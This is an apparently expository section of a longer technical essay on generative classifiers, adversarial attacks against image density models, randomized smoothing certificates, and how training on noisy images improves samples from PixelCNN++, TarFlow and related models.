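### Classifiers built from density models

Density models can also replace the classifier altogether. A generative classifier estimates $p(x \mid y)$, the likelihood of the image given each label $y$, and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

If all labels are equally common, a generative classifier chooses the label under which the image is most likely. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it could also reject an image that is unlikely under every label.

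Early results with digits conflicted. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model, the MP-DBM, and raised its error rate from 0.88 to 97.5 per cent. Schott and colleagues (2019) later found that classifiers built from variational autoencoders resisted attacks better than ordinary classifiers.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested generative classifiers based on Glow on digits and CIFAR-10. The classifiers reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on digits but only 56.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 when trained by maximum likelihood alone. Extra training on the labels raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2 per cent but worsened the likelihood from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

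The low accuracy is understandable, because knowing which of ten equally common labels is correct saves at most $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits, while encoding the image takes about 10,000. A model that ignores the label can therefore have almost as high a log-likelihood as one that uses it. The same imbalance makes wrong labels hard to detect. A difference of about 20 bits between the right label and the others is enough for 99.999 per cent confidence, but log-likelihoods vary by thousands of bits from one photograph to another. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed that test images had almost the same distribution of likelihoods under their most probable wrong label as under the correct one.

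### Why a near-optimal likelihood is not enough

Fetaya and colleagues construct an example in which an almost perfect model doesn't assign a low likelihood to an attacked image, so attacks can't always be detected by low likelihood.

Fetaya and colleagues build on *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which studied a simple high-dimensional dataset. It proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far the average point can be from its nearest misclassified point. In high dimensions, even a very low error rate can put a mistake close to most points. Fetaya and colleagues object that a density model might still detect these mistakes, then give an example in which it fails to do so.

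The data are points in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the two classes are equally common. Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and $1 + \Delta$, with a small fraction $\lambda_1$ inside the ball of radius 1. Class 1 lies almost entirely between radius 2 and 3, with a much smaller fraction $\lambda_2$ inside the same ball. A point in the ball therefore nearly always belongs to class 0. The model fits the distribution of class 1 exactly, but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball of radius $1 + \Delta$.

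Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so the even spread puts almost nothing inside radius 1. Take $d = 3{,}072$, $\Delta = 0.01$, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-6}$. The share of class 0 that the model puts in the inner ball is

$$1.01^{-3072} \approx 5 \times 10^{-14},$$

far below the correct one in a thousand. The error increases the average cost of the data by only about 0.016 bits per point. But because $\lambda_2$ is much larger than $5 \times 10^{-14}$, the model now assigns every point in the inner ball to class 1, with odds of about 20 million to 1.

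Almost half of all data points lie in the shell. An attacker can move any of them into the ball with a change of at most 0.01, and the model then gives it the wrong label with near certainty. The move also raises the point's log-likelihood by about 24 bits, so a detector that flags low-likelihood inputs does not flag it.

A nearly optimal density model can therefore be a very poor classifier under attack. The example is less relevant to unrealistic images, because the moved point really does belong to class 0. The model assigns the point about 1/1,000 of its true density, so it mislabels the point but doesn't overestimate its likelihood.

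### Attacks and blended images

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked their trained models, which they defended with a detector that rejected low-likelihood images. A gradient attack designed to evade the detector succeeded on at most 17 per cent of digits and 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. They also used a boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from a real image with the wrong label and moves step by step towards the image under attack, keeping the wrong label and an acceptable likelihood. This attack failed on every digit but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 photograph, with changes averaging less than one brightness level per colour value.

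To find out why, they scored the images that lie between two real ones from different classes:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

An equal blend of two images ($\alpha = 0.5$) looks like a double exposure. In Fetaya and colleagues' digit examples, the model assigned the blends far lower likelihood than the originals, which leaves a low-likelihood barrier that the boundary attack can't cross. In their CIFAR-10 examples, the blends had higher likelihood than either original photograph, so there was no barrier. They report similar phenomena in PixelCNN++, so this is relevant to autoregressive models as well as flows.

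The Gaussian centred on a grey image gives the same result. Averaging two independent samples halves the variance, which raises the log-density by about 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension. Digits probably behave differently because they are almost entirely black and white, and blending two of them produces greys that real digits rarely contain.

A double exposure of a frog and a lorry is unrealistic, so assigning it a higher likelihood than either photograph is the kind of error that Meng and colleagues describe. But someone has to make the blend and give it to the model, so the error isn't evidence about the model's samples.

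### Generative classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent generative classifiers mostly use diffusion models. They add noise to the image and choose the label that best helps the network predict that noise. A reliable result requires dozens to hundreds of network evaluations per label, an amount of computation that *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls "impractically high". It also reports that generative classifiers have significant advantages over ordinary classifiers when test images differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as a change of background or setting.

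*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) used an autoregressive model instead. The model predicts 680 codes for an image, from coarse to fine, and gives their exact likelihood in a single pass for each label. The first 55 codes are usually enough to rule out most labels. On 100 ImageNet classes, its accuracy was less than 1 per cent below that of a diffusion classifier, and it used one eighty-ninth of the computation.

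This model is also sensitive to details that people can't see, even though it predicts codes instead of pixels. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to the features from which the tokenizer computes the codes, the decoded image looked almost the same, but 69 per cent of the codes changed and the likelihood shifted noticeably. They improved accuracy by adding up the likelihoods of several noisy copies, which resembles randomized smoothing.

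They didn't find the robustness to changed conditions that others report for diffusion classifiers, so that advantage may come from diffusion models rather than from generative classification in general. Resistance to attacks also seems to vary. Chen and colleagues cite work that proves guarantees for diffusion classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on diffusion models' internal features and found some resistance, but less than in the best adversarially trained networks.

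Adversarial training was still the standard defence in early 2026. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, all rely on it. The paper uses diffusion models to generate extra training images and to guide the classifier's internal features during adversarial training. The trained classifier labels images without computing any likelihood.

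## Training on noisy images as a test of the explanation

If unrealistic images get high likelihoods for much the same reason that adversarial examples fool classifiers, a defence for classifiers might also improve an autoregressive model's samples. Meng and colleagues adapted one such defence, randomized smoothing, and their samples improved a great deal. How strongly this result supports the analogy depends on what randomized smoothing does for a classifier and on what else changed when they adapted it.

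### Randomized smoothing of a classifier

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a more robust one, $g$. To label an image $x$, $g$ makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, applies $f$ to all of them and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A small change to $x$ hardly affects the collection of noisy copies as a whole, so it can't shift many votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into a guarantee. If $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$, then no change shorter than

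$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the label that $g$ returns. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that $f$ labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "frog" and 10 per cent "cat". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, so the certified radius is

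$$R = 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64.$$

An attacker limited to this length could change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about three brightness levels, or a single value by 163. The noise has a standard deviation of 128 levels, so it masks the attacker's change.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst possible $f$ that still labels 90 per cent of the copies "frog". This classifier divides pixel space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. After the change, the share of "frog" votes is

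$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is 75 per cent for a change of length 0.3 and reaches 50 per cent at 0.64. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

In practice, they estimate the shares from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Even if all the copies are classified the same way, this many copies can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$.

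The method also requires a classifier that works on noisy images. Noise this strong moves images far from anything in an ordinary training set, so Cohen and colleagues train $f$ on noisy photographs too. Stronger noise lets the method certify larger changes but lowers the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave 49 per cent of the photographs a correct and certified label, and its accuracy without an attack was 67 per cent. For a radius of 3, they had to raise $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1, and the two figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent.

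### Noise on the training images

Meng and colleagues smooth the data instead of the model. They add Gaussian noise to the training photographs, fit a PixelCNN++ to the noisy photographs, generate noisy images from it and then remove the noise. The model's target is the distribution

$$q(\tilde{x}) = \int q(\tilde{x} \mid x)\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\, dx,$$

where $x$ is a clean photograph, $\tilde{x}$ is a noisy one and $q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ is the noise distribution.

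Like randomized smoothing, this method uses Gaussian noise and a network trained on noisy photographs. But it takes no vote over noisy copies, so it provides no certificate limiting how much a small change can raise an image's likelihood or how high the likelihood of an unrealistic image can be.

They hypothesise that the noise makes a model less vulnerable to compounding errors. This is plausible for small errors. With brightness rescaled to run from −1 to 1, they used noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ for CIFAR-10 and celebrity portraits and $\sigma = 0.5$ for handwritten digits, or about 38 and 64 brightness levels. Suppose the model draws one pixel of a clear sky 10 levels too dark. Clean photographs contain hardly any such contexts, but with noise of 38 levels, a deviation of 10 is ordinary, so the network has trained on many contexts like it.

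Noise can mask an error in a single pixel, but not one that covers many pixels, such as a badly drawn leg. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values. If each is 38 levels too dark, which is one standard deviation of the noise, the whole patch deviates by $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$ standard deviations. The certificate for classifiers has the same limitation because it depends on the total length of a change.

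### Removing the noise

The simpler way to remove the noise uses the gradient of the log-likelihood that the first network has learned:

$$\bar{x} = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}).$$

If the network fits the noisy distribution perfectly, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the clean images that could have produced $\tilde{x}$, weighted by how probable each one is given $\tilde{x}$. Suppose a clean colour value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.1. After adding noise with standard deviation 0.3, the noisy value has a variance of $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1$, and the formula moves it $0.09/0.1 = 90$ per cent of the way to $\mu$. A noisy value 0.4 above $\mu$ therefore ends up 0.04 above it.

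Averaging gives poor results when a noisy image could have come from several quite different originals. Meng and colleagues demonstrate this with an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −0.3 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 merges them into a single hump. A noisy value of 0 could have come from either distribution, so the average of its possible originals is 0, where the original density is 45 times lower than at the peaks. The original mixture has 2.3 per cent of its values within 0.1 of the centre, but perfect one-step denoising raises this to about 18 per cent. Reducing the noise to 0.1 makes the method work much better in this example, but the distribution is then harder for the first network to learn.

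Their alternative is a second PixelCNN++, which learns the distribution $p_\theta(x \mid \tilde{x})$ of clean images given a noisy one. They stack the noisy image above the clean one, so a CIFAR-10 pair forms a picture 64 pixels high and 32 wide. In raster order, the whole noisy image then precedes the first clean pixel. The second network's training loss counts only the clean half. To generate an image, they sample a noisy image from the first network and then a clean one from the second.

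Sampling avoids the averaging problem only if the second network is flexible enough. In the example with two curves, a denoiser with one logistic curve still left values in the gap, while one with two moved most of them to one peak or the other.

### A lower bound on the likelihood

The two networks together define a distribution over clean images, but its exact likelihood is an integral over all possible noisy images, which nobody can compute. Meng and colleagues therefore use a lower bound:

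$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(\tilde{x}\mid x)}\Big[\log p_\theta(\tilde{x}) \;+\; \log p_\theta(x \mid \tilde{x}) \;-\; \log q(\tilde{x} \mid x)\Big].$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the noisy image under the first network, and the second is the log-likelihood of the clean image under the second network. The third corrects for the randomness of the added noise. It is the same for every photograph when $\sigma$ is fixed, so maximising the bound is equivalent to training the two networks separately by maximum likelihood.

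The difference between the log-likelihood and the bound is the KL divergence from $q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$ to the model's distribution over noisy images given $x$. A poor bound can therefore come from a poor likelihood, a large KL divergence, or both.

### How much noise to add

The noise level $\sigma$ determines how the work is divided between the two networks. Without noise, the first network has to model the original photographs and the second only has to copy its input. With infinite noise, the noisy image contains no information about the photograph, so the first network's task is trivial and the second becomes an ordinary PixelCNN++ that generates images from scratch. Good samples require a level in between, where both tasks are manageable.

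Meng and colleagues take $\sigma$ mainly from a rule of thumb:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{median distance between two images in the dataset}}{2\sqrt{D}}.$$

Noise on $D$ values has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, so the rule makes the noise half as long as the distance between two typical images. For CIFAR-10, a $\sigma$ of 0.3 corresponds to a noise length of about 17 and a median distance between images of about 33.

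Two typical photographs remain easy to tell apart at this noise level. If $x$ and $x'$ are 33 apart, a noisy copy of $x$ favours $x$ over $x'$ by an average of

$$\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx 6{,}100 \text{ nats}.$$

The noise therefore blurs fine texture but leaves the layout of the picture almost fully determined. Judging by the same distances, a certificate like that of Cohen and colleagues would probably help little here. In their units, two typical CIFAR-10 images are about 17 apart, or 26 times the certified radius of 0.64. A meaningless smear is probably much farther than 0.64 from any photograph, so a guarantee that holds only near photographs would not cover it.

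Learning $\sigma$ by maximising the bound produced a very large $\sigma$, which gave better likelihoods but worse samples. A plausible reason is that as $\sigma$ grows, the method approaches an ordinary PixelCNN++, which has excellent likelihoods.

### What noise does to a steep density

Meng and colleagues prove that smoothing can't increase the maximum steepness of a one-dimensional density. Their theorem covers continuous, bounded densities and noise that is symmetric and has the same shape everywhere, under a mild condition on the tails. The slope of the smoothed density at any point is a weighted average of the original slopes, so it can't be steeper than the steepest of them.

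For Gaussian noise the improvement can be enormous. The radial profile of the thin ring has a width of 0.01 and a maximum slope of 2,420. Adding noise of 0.3 widens the profile to $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.3$, and its maximum slope becomes

$$\frac{0.242}{0.01^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 2.7.$$

The theorem doesn't apply to whole-number pixel values, which have no continuous density, but a simple argument still limits how steep the correct prediction can be. The noise on each colour value is independent of everything else, so the correct prediction for a noisy value, given the noisy values before it, is a distribution of clean values blurred by a Gaussian. The slope of this blurred distribution can't exceed the steepest slope of the Gaussian, which is $0.242/\sigma^2$, or about 2.7 for $\sigma = 0.3$. This holds for any set of photographs and any context.

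Steepness alone does not make the ring hard to fit, so noise probably helps more by filling the gaps than by reducing the steepness. With noise of 0.3, the density at the centre is about 30 times lower than on the ring, instead of roughly $e^{5000}$ times, so a model that puts a little probability there is only slightly wrong. When Meng and colleagues added noise of 0.5 to the distribution with ten peaks, the peaks merged, and three logistic curves then fitted it reasonably well. The denoising step still has to restore the gaps afterwards.

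Gaussian noise also makes every context possible, so the next pixel has a correct distribution even after a pixel that no clean image could contain. The training set may still contain no examples near that context.

Meng and colleagues offer a second interpretation, in which training with a small amount of noise of variance $\eta$ is approximately the same as maximising

$$\log p_\theta(x) + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

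on clean photographs. The added term penalises sharp peaks. For a normal curve of width $s$, it equals $-\eta/(2s^2)$ for each value, so narrow curves become expensive. They reason that photographs should lie near local peaks of the likelihood, which typical samples of a distribution need not do. In either case, the term only flattens the likelihood around photographs. It contains no penalty for giving high likelihood to unrealistic images far from them.

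### Results on artificial distributions

On small artificial distributions, smoothing improved both the samples and the likelihood. With two logistic curves in each stage, Meng and colleagues captured all six peaks of the distribution on which an ordinary model with eight had failed. Of the three types of noise they tried, Gaussian gave a better likelihood bound than Laplace or uniform. With all three, adding noise improved the bound up to a point and then worsened it, as the division of work between the two stages would suggest.

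In two dimensions they used noise of 0.3 and compared models with similar numbers of parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Negative log-likelihood | Rings | Olympic rings |
|---|---|---|
| MADE, three curves | 3.26 | 1.27 |
| MADE, six curves | 2.81 | 0.80 |
| MADE with smoothing, three curves | 2.71 | 0.80 |

The smoothed model did at least as well as the ordinary one while using half as many curves for each prediction. Smoothing also improved RealNVP, a flow model, from 1.80 to 1.32 on the Olympic rings and from 3.72 to 3.64 on a checkerboard, so the gain isn't specific to logistic curves.

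These experiments are the best evidence that smoothing makes thin, separated data easier to model. The denoising step had limits here too. With only two curves, the model drew the intersections of the Olympic rings badly, because a noisy point near an intersection could have come from several places. One-step denoising gave poor results on both datasets.

### Results on photographs

On CIFAR-10, Meng and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary PixelCNN++. For the side-by-side samples, the ordinary network had about as many parameters as their two networks combined. The table includes the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which, like FID, compares the features of real and generated images.

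| Model | Inception score (higher is better) | FID | KID | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 5.30 | 54.25 | 0.046 | 2.92 |
| Noise, then one gradient step | 7.50 | 57.53 | 0.052 | – |
| Noise, then a second PixelCNN++ | 7.84 | 29.83 | 0.022 | at most 3.53 |

The two-step method nearly halved the FID. Some of its samples were also compared with their nearest training images, by both pixel distance and Inception features, to check that the model was not copying them.

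The scores conflict on how much of the gain comes from the noise itself. With one-step denoising, the Inception score rises almost as much as with the second network, but FID and KID are slightly worse than for the ordinary PixelCNN++. Meng and colleagues find the one-step samples more realistic than the ordinary ones, though they point out stray pixels with wild colours. A reasonable reading is that training on noisy photographs produces more recognisable objects, while the leftover noise and blur that the second network removes worsen FID.

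They also applied the gradient step to samples from an ordinary PixelCNN++ trained without noise, and none of the several step sizes they tried improved the samples. This rules out the idea that the gradient step helps by itself, but it is a weak control because the formula is a denoiser only for a model of noisy images, and Dalal and colleagues had already found that gradient steps on a PixelCNN++ made real digits worse. A more informative control would keep the second network and replace the Gaussian noise with some other loss of detail.

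### Whether the gain confirms the cause

Meng and colleagues report no likelihoods for unrealistic images before or after smoothing. Their experiment measures sample quality, which could improve for reasons unrelated to the likelihoods the model assigns to such images.

The bound on test photographs can't fill this gap, because bad samples hardly affect the test likelihood. Even if smoothing turned nine in ten samples from unrealistic images into photographs, the gain would be only 0.001 bits per dimension. The score instead worsened by 0.61 bits per dimension, from 2.92 to 3.53, or about 1,870 bits for a whole image. That loss must have another cause, such as a poorer fit to fine texture or a loose bound. Pope and colleagues also found worse scores on clean photographs for their adversarially trained flows, but they did measure the flows' improvement under attack.

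Simple arithmetic suggests how noise could affect the ranking of images. An ordinary PixelCNN++ encodes an all-black image in 2.91 fewer bits per colour value than an average photograph. Now add noise of 38 levels to both. To the nearest brightness level, any model needs at least 7.3 bits on average for each noisy value of the black image, since the noise itself is that unpredictable. CIFAR-10 colour values vary around the average image with a standard deviation of about 63 levels, so a noisy value can carry at most

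$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{63^2}{38^2}\right) \approx 0.95 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the photograph. A perfect model of noisy photographs therefore needs at most 8.25 bits per value. The black image's advantage shrinks from 2.91 bits to 0.95 at most, and it could disappear if the model also learns that photographs are rarely black.

So noise could well make likelihood a better guide to realism, but someone would have to measure it. One could take samples from an ordinary PixelCNN++ that people judged unrealistic, add the same noise to them and to test photographs, and score both sets with the first of the two networks. If the explanation is right, the unrealistic samples should rank lower relative to the photographs than they do under the ordinary model.

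The same calculation suggests that the gain may instead come from the first network having less detail to model. It has to learn at most 0.95 bits of information per colour value about the photograph, compared with the 2.92 bits that PixelCNN++ uses for a clean one. Most of the difference is fine texture, which dominates the ordinary training objective, so the network can use more of its capacity for layout and shape.

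Reducing the number of brightness levels has a similar effect without any random noise. Meng and colleagues note that Glow's samples look better when it models only the five most significant bits of each colour value, though the colours become less accurate. They also describe a subscale pixel network (SPN), which generates the three most significant bits first and uses another network to generate the rest. Three bits give eight brightness levels, each covering 32 of the original levels. Each photograph has only one coarse version, so the likelihood of this two-stage model is exact. If coarse levels improve samples about as much as Gaussian noise does, the connection with adversarial defences isn't needed to explain the improvement. Meng and colleagues don't make this comparison on CIFAR-10.

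The second network could explain much of the improvement in FID. An ordinary PixelCNN++ predicts a pixel from those above it and to its left, while the denoising network also receives the noisy image, which gives it a rough version of everything below and to the right. Averaged over a 5 by 5 block, the noise is only about 8 brightness levels, so this rough version shows shapes quite well. A mistake in the clean image is then less likely to distort the rest of the picture, because the noisy image still guides later predictions toward the same layout. Giving the baseline as many parameters controls for model size but not for this extra information.

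A third possibility is that noisy contexts reduce exposure bias, one of the causes Meng and colleagues propose for bad samples. That would support their account but would not show that the bad samples had high likelihoods.

### Noise in later flows

Later models have added noise with great success, mostly without the comparison to adversarial examples. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced TarFlow, which stacks several autoregressive flows. Each flow uses a transformer to predict image patches, and successive flows run through the patches in opposite directions. To improve the samples, they add Gaussian noise to the training images with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about six brightness levels. The uniform noise that flows normally use to make whole-number pixels continuous has a standard deviation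 of only 0.002. They then remove noise from the samples with the same gradient step as Meng and colleagues.

Likelihood and sample quality diverge even more in TarFlow than in the CIFAR-10 results. Trained with uniform noise, TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, compared with 3.20 for the best earlier model. But when Zhai and colleagues tried to generate images after this training, they had constant numerical problems and could not produce sensible images. With Gaussian noise of 0.05 instead, the best TarFlow had an FID of 2.66 on class-labelled images of the same size.

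They suggest that very narrow noise forces the flow to stretch a nearly discrete set of points over a whole Gaussian, which makes the map numerically unstable. They add that the inverse map, which generates images, has to work for any Gaussian input, but training without noise covers only a finite set of points. Both reasons concern the map from noise to images, and neither requires unrealistic images to have high likelihoods.

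In an ablation with noise levels of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, FID was best at low noise for the raw samples but at a moderate level after denoising. At a fixed noise level, architectures with a better training loss also had a better FID. Likelihood was therefore a useful guide among models trained at the same noise level, but it is much less useful for comparing models across noise levels, because they learn different distributions.

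These low FIDs also come partly from guidance, a technique TarFlow uses to move each prediction for a given class further away from the prediction made without a class label. In one comparison by Zhai and colleagues, guidance reduced the FID from 25.3 to 5.7 while the noise stayed at 0.05. *The Coupling Within* (2026) still credits both TarFlow's small input noise and its change of architecture with greatly improving generalisation.

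Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *STARFlow*, applied the method to the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of pixels, with noise of 0.3 on the codes. Their training objective has the same three terms as the bound of Meng and colleagues. They first removed the noise with a gradient step. Replacing this step with a decoder trained to turn noisy codes into clean pictures improved the FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels from 2.96 to 2.40. A learned second stage again beat the gradient step, though they also trained the decoder with perceptual and GAN losses, which reward realistic texture directly.

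### Noisy contexts without a likelihood

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Next-Token*, use noise specifically against exposure bias. Their model, xAR, generates an image in blocks of codes called cells. During training, they mix each cell $X_n$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon_n$,

$$F_n = (1 - t_n)X_n + t_n\,\epsilon_n,$$

where $t_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that they draw separately for each cell. The network learns to recover a cell from its own noisy version and the noisy versions of all earlier cells. In sampling, it removes the noise from one cell over several steps, and then uses the clean result as context for the next.

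The largest xAR model, with 1.1 billion parameters, achieved an FID of 1.24 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a record at the time. Ren and colleagues attribute part of this to the noisy contexts. But each image has 16 by 16 codes, and cells of 8 by 8 codes work best, so the model generates only four cells per image. Errors can pass from one cell to the next three times, compared with 1,023 times from pixel to pixel in a small CIFAR-10 image. Within a cell, xAR works much like a diffusion model. The result is therefore consistent with noisy contexts helping, but it doesn't show how much they help. It also isn't evidence about the likelihoods of bad images, because xAR is trained with a squared error instead of a likelihood.

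### Many noise levels

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of noise level in TarFlow more closely in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*. With too little noise, the samples had rich texture but poor overall structure. With more noise, the structure improved, but the gradient step left the images blurry. They call this the noise dilemma. It is the same trade-off as in Meng and colleagues' work, but in large photographs.

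Their model, iTARFlow, learns the likelihood of noisy images at every level between 0.01 and a maximum. It generates an image patch by patch at the maximum level, then removes the noise gradually by following

$$dx_t = -t\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x_t, t)\,dt$$

down to the lowest level. About ten steps are enough.

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of denoising 64 by 64 pixel images generated by a small TarFlow trained at a noise level of 0.3. The usual single gradient step gave an FID of 5.22. The gradual denoiser from a separately trained iTARFlow gave 2.08, almost the same as for iTARFlow's own samples (2.05). The noisy samples were evidently good already, and most of the visible damage came from how the single step removed the noise. This strengthens the case that the second network was responsible for much of the FID gain on CIFAR-10.

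| ImageNet image size | TarFlow, FID | iTARFlow, FID | Maximum noise in iTARFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2.66 | 1.68 | 0.3 |
| 128 × 128 | 5.03 | 2.44 | 0.5 |
| 256 × 256 | 5.56 | 3.32 | 0.7 |

Part of the gain in the table comes from a better architecture, which alone reduced TarFlow's FID at the largest size from 5.56 to 4.69 in Gu and colleagues' tests. The noise level grows with the image size because larger images have more pixels for each object, so the object stays recognizable under stronger noise, as Cohen and colleagues also noted for classifiers. Doubling the width and height gives four pixels where there was one, and averaging them halves the noise.

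Even at a noise level of 0.7, Chen and colleagues found an excess of blurry images among 50,000 samples of 256 by 256 pixels. Most of the blurry images were distorted in the bottom right corner, where this model starts. They suspect that the model draws the first patch badly because it has no context, and that the error then spreads to later patches. The lack of context can't be the whole explanation, because the model also predicts the first patch without context during training, but the pattern does look like a compounding error that noise didn't prevent.

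Other samples had a completely black background, which Chen and colleagues attribute to strong guidance. Density models often give such flat areas high likelihoods, so these unrealistic images may have high likelihoods too. iTARFlow can compute the exact likelihood of its noisy samples, but the paper doesn't report likelihoods for the failed ones.
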